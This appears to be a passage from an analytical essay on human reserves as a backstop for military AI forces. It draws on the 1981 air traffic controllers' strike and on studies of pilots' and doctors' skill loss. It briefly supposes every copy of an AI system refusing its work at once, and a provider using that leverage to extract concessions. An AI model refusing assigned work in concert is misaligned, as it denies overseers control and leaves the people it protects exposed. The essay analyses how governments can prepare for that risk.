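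On the first day, airlines lost about 35 per cent of their flights. The FAA then ordered them to cancel about half their peak-hour flights at 22 major airports, kept aircraft up to 30 miles apart and banned small planes from flying on instruments. The National Transportation Safety Board surveyed 45 control facilities that August and September. Its report, *Air Traffic Control System*, put capacity at 75 to 83 per cent of the airlines' previous schedules and found that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedure. Half the workforce could handle about four-fifths of the traffic because the FAA chose which flights to drop.

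McLure (1986) told Congress in *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* that the FAA lifted the last of its special restrictions in December 1983, 28 months after the strike began. If traffic had stayed at 80 per cent of normal throughout, the country would have lost the equivalent of 5.6 months of normal flying, compared with 28 months if it had had no reserve and the wait had been the same.

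Replacing the controllers took much longer than restoring the flights. The FAA had 13,200 fully qualified controllers before the strike, 3,400 after it, and only 8,300 in September 1985. It roughly halved the usual four to five years of training, but about half the recruits failed or withdrew. GAO found in 1988 that it took about 100 applicants to produce one fully qualified controller. According to Krakowski (2008), *Air Traffic Control Facility Staffing*, the FAA did not reach full staffing until 1992, eleven years after the strike, by which time almost 28,000 people had entered its academy.

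The strain increased as traffic returned. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1986) reports that overtime rose from 377,000 hours in the last full year before the strike to 908,000 in 1985. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body, judged in January 1982 that the system was as safe as it had been before the strike, but no longer thought so four years later. Most controllers and supervisors still rated safety as adequate or better. A reserve's performance over six months may therefore be a poor guide to its performance after four years.

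The government had also prepared for a strike. PATCO members had nearly halted commercial flights in 1970 by calling in sick, and the ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981* notes that officials and airlines had drawn up detailed strike plans long before 1981. The strikers expected grounded aircraft to strengthen their position, but *More Than a Labor Dispute* reports that the plans largely prevented that. In the bargaining model, the strikers had overestimated the government's break-up cost and underestimated their own loss, R, which turned out to be their careers.

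An AI force would be harder to cover for than the striking controllers were. More than half of the 8,000 were controllers who had stayed at work, returned in time or never belonged to the union. If every copy of an AI system refused together, none would be left working. The supervisors and military controllers alone came to about 23 per cent of the former workforce, and the supervisors could step in only because they knew the controllers' job. Officers who had only supervised an AI system might not be able to do its work. The FAA could also reduce the workload by telling airlines to cancel half their peak-hour flights, but a ministry of defence cannot limit an enemy's attacks this way.

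### Do unused skills fade?

Airline pilots are a good group to study for skill loss because they train thoroughly and then let computers do most of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots could still read their instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, even though only two ever practised with both the autopilot and its guidance display switched off.

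The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival and approach with no significant error. Three descended below the minimum safe height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. When the airspeed reading was false, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 15 went on to trigger the stall warning.

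Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying made more navigation errors without it. The study had only 16 volunteers and no comparison group that flew without automation, so it cannot show how much skill the volunteers had lost. But its result matches a 1971 experiment described by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill after four months without flying but forgot a good deal of the procedures. Even hand-eye skills need some practice. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a hand-flown approach and found that accuracy differed significantly between groups with different amounts of practice and training.

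If missile crews are like pilots, they may remember how to work the launcher but struggle to decide which target matters most or whether a radar is faulty. The government would need them to make those decisions if the AI system stopped.

The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards.

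Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the doctors may have been busier. Sánchez (2026) reviewed AI and medical diagnosis in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence of lost skill, and treated this study as an early signal.

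A more careful trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI and 27.2 per cent after, a difference that chance could easily explain. The less experienced doctors did better with AI and were no worse after they stopped using it. The researchers planned the comparison in advance and ran the trial for much longer than the Polish study, so it should probably count for more, although it was small and did not assign doctors to AI at random.

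Neither study shows what would happen to a military reserve, because all these doctors kept examining patients every week. A reserve backing up an autonomous force might go months without doing comparable work. Casner told Inside Science that the problem gets worse as automation becomes more capable, because it pushes the pilot further away from the task.

Armed forces have already had to restore neglected skills. By 2006, the US Naval Academy had stopped teaching celestial navigation, which fixes a ship's position from the stars, because satellite positioning seemed to have made it unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015 because an enemy might jam the satellites or attack a ship's computers. The lessons were too brief to prepare students to navigate a destroyer across the Pacific.

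In 2018, after two collisions killed 17 American sailors, the US Navy tested 164 junior officers in ship-handling simulators, and only 27 passed without concerns. The Navy had cut their classroom training years earlier, so this is better evidence about missed practice than about automation. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2013 that soldiers who leave decisions about force to machines may also lose practice in moral judgement. She did not measure this effect, but it matters because a reserve would have to make such decisions on its first day.

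Skill loss would weaken the government's bargaining position before anyone noticed. If the 200-person reserve lost half its ability, r would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and the demand would rise from 64 to 82. In a crisis, the demand would rise from 280 to 370.

### Practising without the AI

One remedy is to switch the AI off regularly and make people do the work. Doing this one day a month, at 40 per cent protection, would cost about $2.4 million a year in lost defence on the example's figures. A ministry could reduce the risk by exercising one region at a time, but it would have to stop the exercises during a war.

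Simulators are safer than a real switch-off, and Casner and colleagues cite evidence that they can preserve this kind of thinking skill. But the ministry would have to make sure that the simulators did not also depend on the AI provider. Only a real switch-off can show whether the reserve's phones, maps and spare parts still work.

The exercises also need to vary. Pilots in the simulator study who had sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, possibly because their airlines rehearsed the same few failures each time. After the 1981 strike, controllers and supervisors told GAO that on-the-job training was weakest on back-up systems, emergencies, holding patterns and bad weather. An exercise held on a clear day with a week's notice would not prepare a reserve for most of the situations in which it would be needed.

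### Are people too slow?

Practice may not help if an AI-equipped enemy attacks faster than people can respond. Suppose the 200-person reserve can shoot down 10 drones a minute. Against an attack of 25 a minute, it stops 40%, the r of 0.4 in the table. If the enemy's AI can coordinate 100 a minute, the same crews stop only 10%. With r at 0.1, the provider's demand rises from 64 to 91, close to the 100 it could ask for if the government had only guards. Even 0.1 may overstate the reserve's value, since a port hit by 90 drones could be as useless as one hit by 100.

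The objection is strongest in air defence and cyber defence, where seconds matter. People would be at less of a disadvantage in moving fuel, repairing vehicles, clearing mines or guarding a border crossing. But a government would probably give an AI system the most time-critical work first, so the human reserve would be weakest where the government depended most on the provider.

A slow reserve can still shorten the gap. Suppose the 200 people concentrate on connecting, testing and correcting the substitute, and cut its installation time from 18 months to nine. Even with r at 0.1, the provider's demand falls to about 50, compared with 64 when the reserve could still stop two-fifths of the drones but did not speed up the replacement. In a crisis, the two demands are about 213 and 280.

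The same experts may be unable to operate the current weapons and work on the replacement at the same time. By 1985 air traffic supervisors were spending over 35 per cent of their time handling aircraft, and almost half of them said this hindered their supervision. Some trainees were learning from other trainees. One controller, fully qualified for only eight months, was training a second student despite feeling unready to teach. A ministry would therefore do well to assign some of its best people to the replacement from the start, rather than to the missile launchers.

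None of this helps a country that could lose a war in a week. Waiting nine months for a replacement is then as bad as waiting 18, and only a substitute that takes over within hours, such as a tested standby model, would reduce the demand much. Human reserves are more useful when the danger lasts for months, or when the standby model has also refused.

### What readiness costs

A large reserve is hard to justify by its effect on bargaining alone. Suppose, as with the standby model, that the government expects a peacetime demand once in 20 years and a crisis demand once in 100. The 1,000-person reserve would save about $12 million a year in concessions and cost $100 million. The 200-person reserve would save $6.6 million and cost $20 million.

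The 200-person reserve would roughly pay for itself if its members were part-time soldiers. The Reserve Forces Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, estimated in 2013 that a reservist who had not been called up cost less than a third as much as a full-time service member. At that rate, the reserve would cost a little over $6 million a year. If the provider left in a crisis, the reserve would also cut the break-up cost by $660 million.

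But part-timers get less practice, and the pilot studies suggest that judgement fades sooner than hand skills. The cheapest good reservists are probably people who use the skill every day in another job, as the military controllers of 1981 had done at their own airfields. There may be few civilian jobs that use air-defence skills, so the government would have to pay more people full-time or accept a lower r.

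### When the reserve has demands of its own

People who replace an old force then have an interest in keeping it out. Five years after the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike, GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986) found that 60 per cent of working controllers and 85 per cent of facility managers opposed rehiring any of the controllers the FAA had fired. The people who had helped the government through the strike now opposed one way of easing its continuing shortage of experienced controllers. In June 1987 the new workforce gained its own union.

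Like the rival forces that rulers keep to counterbalance an army, an armed reserve might go beyond objecting and resist being disbanded once the AI force was working again. To protect its budget, the reserve could also exaggerate the AI system's faults, and ministers who no longer understood the work would struggle to check its claims.

The smallest reserve could have the most concentrated power. If 60 guards control all the fuel and communications, they can idle the whole AI force, so they become a provider with hold-up power of their own. A government could divide the sites among separate units and arrange supplies so that losing one site would not stop the force. This would take more than 60 people, but no single commander could then shut down the whole force.
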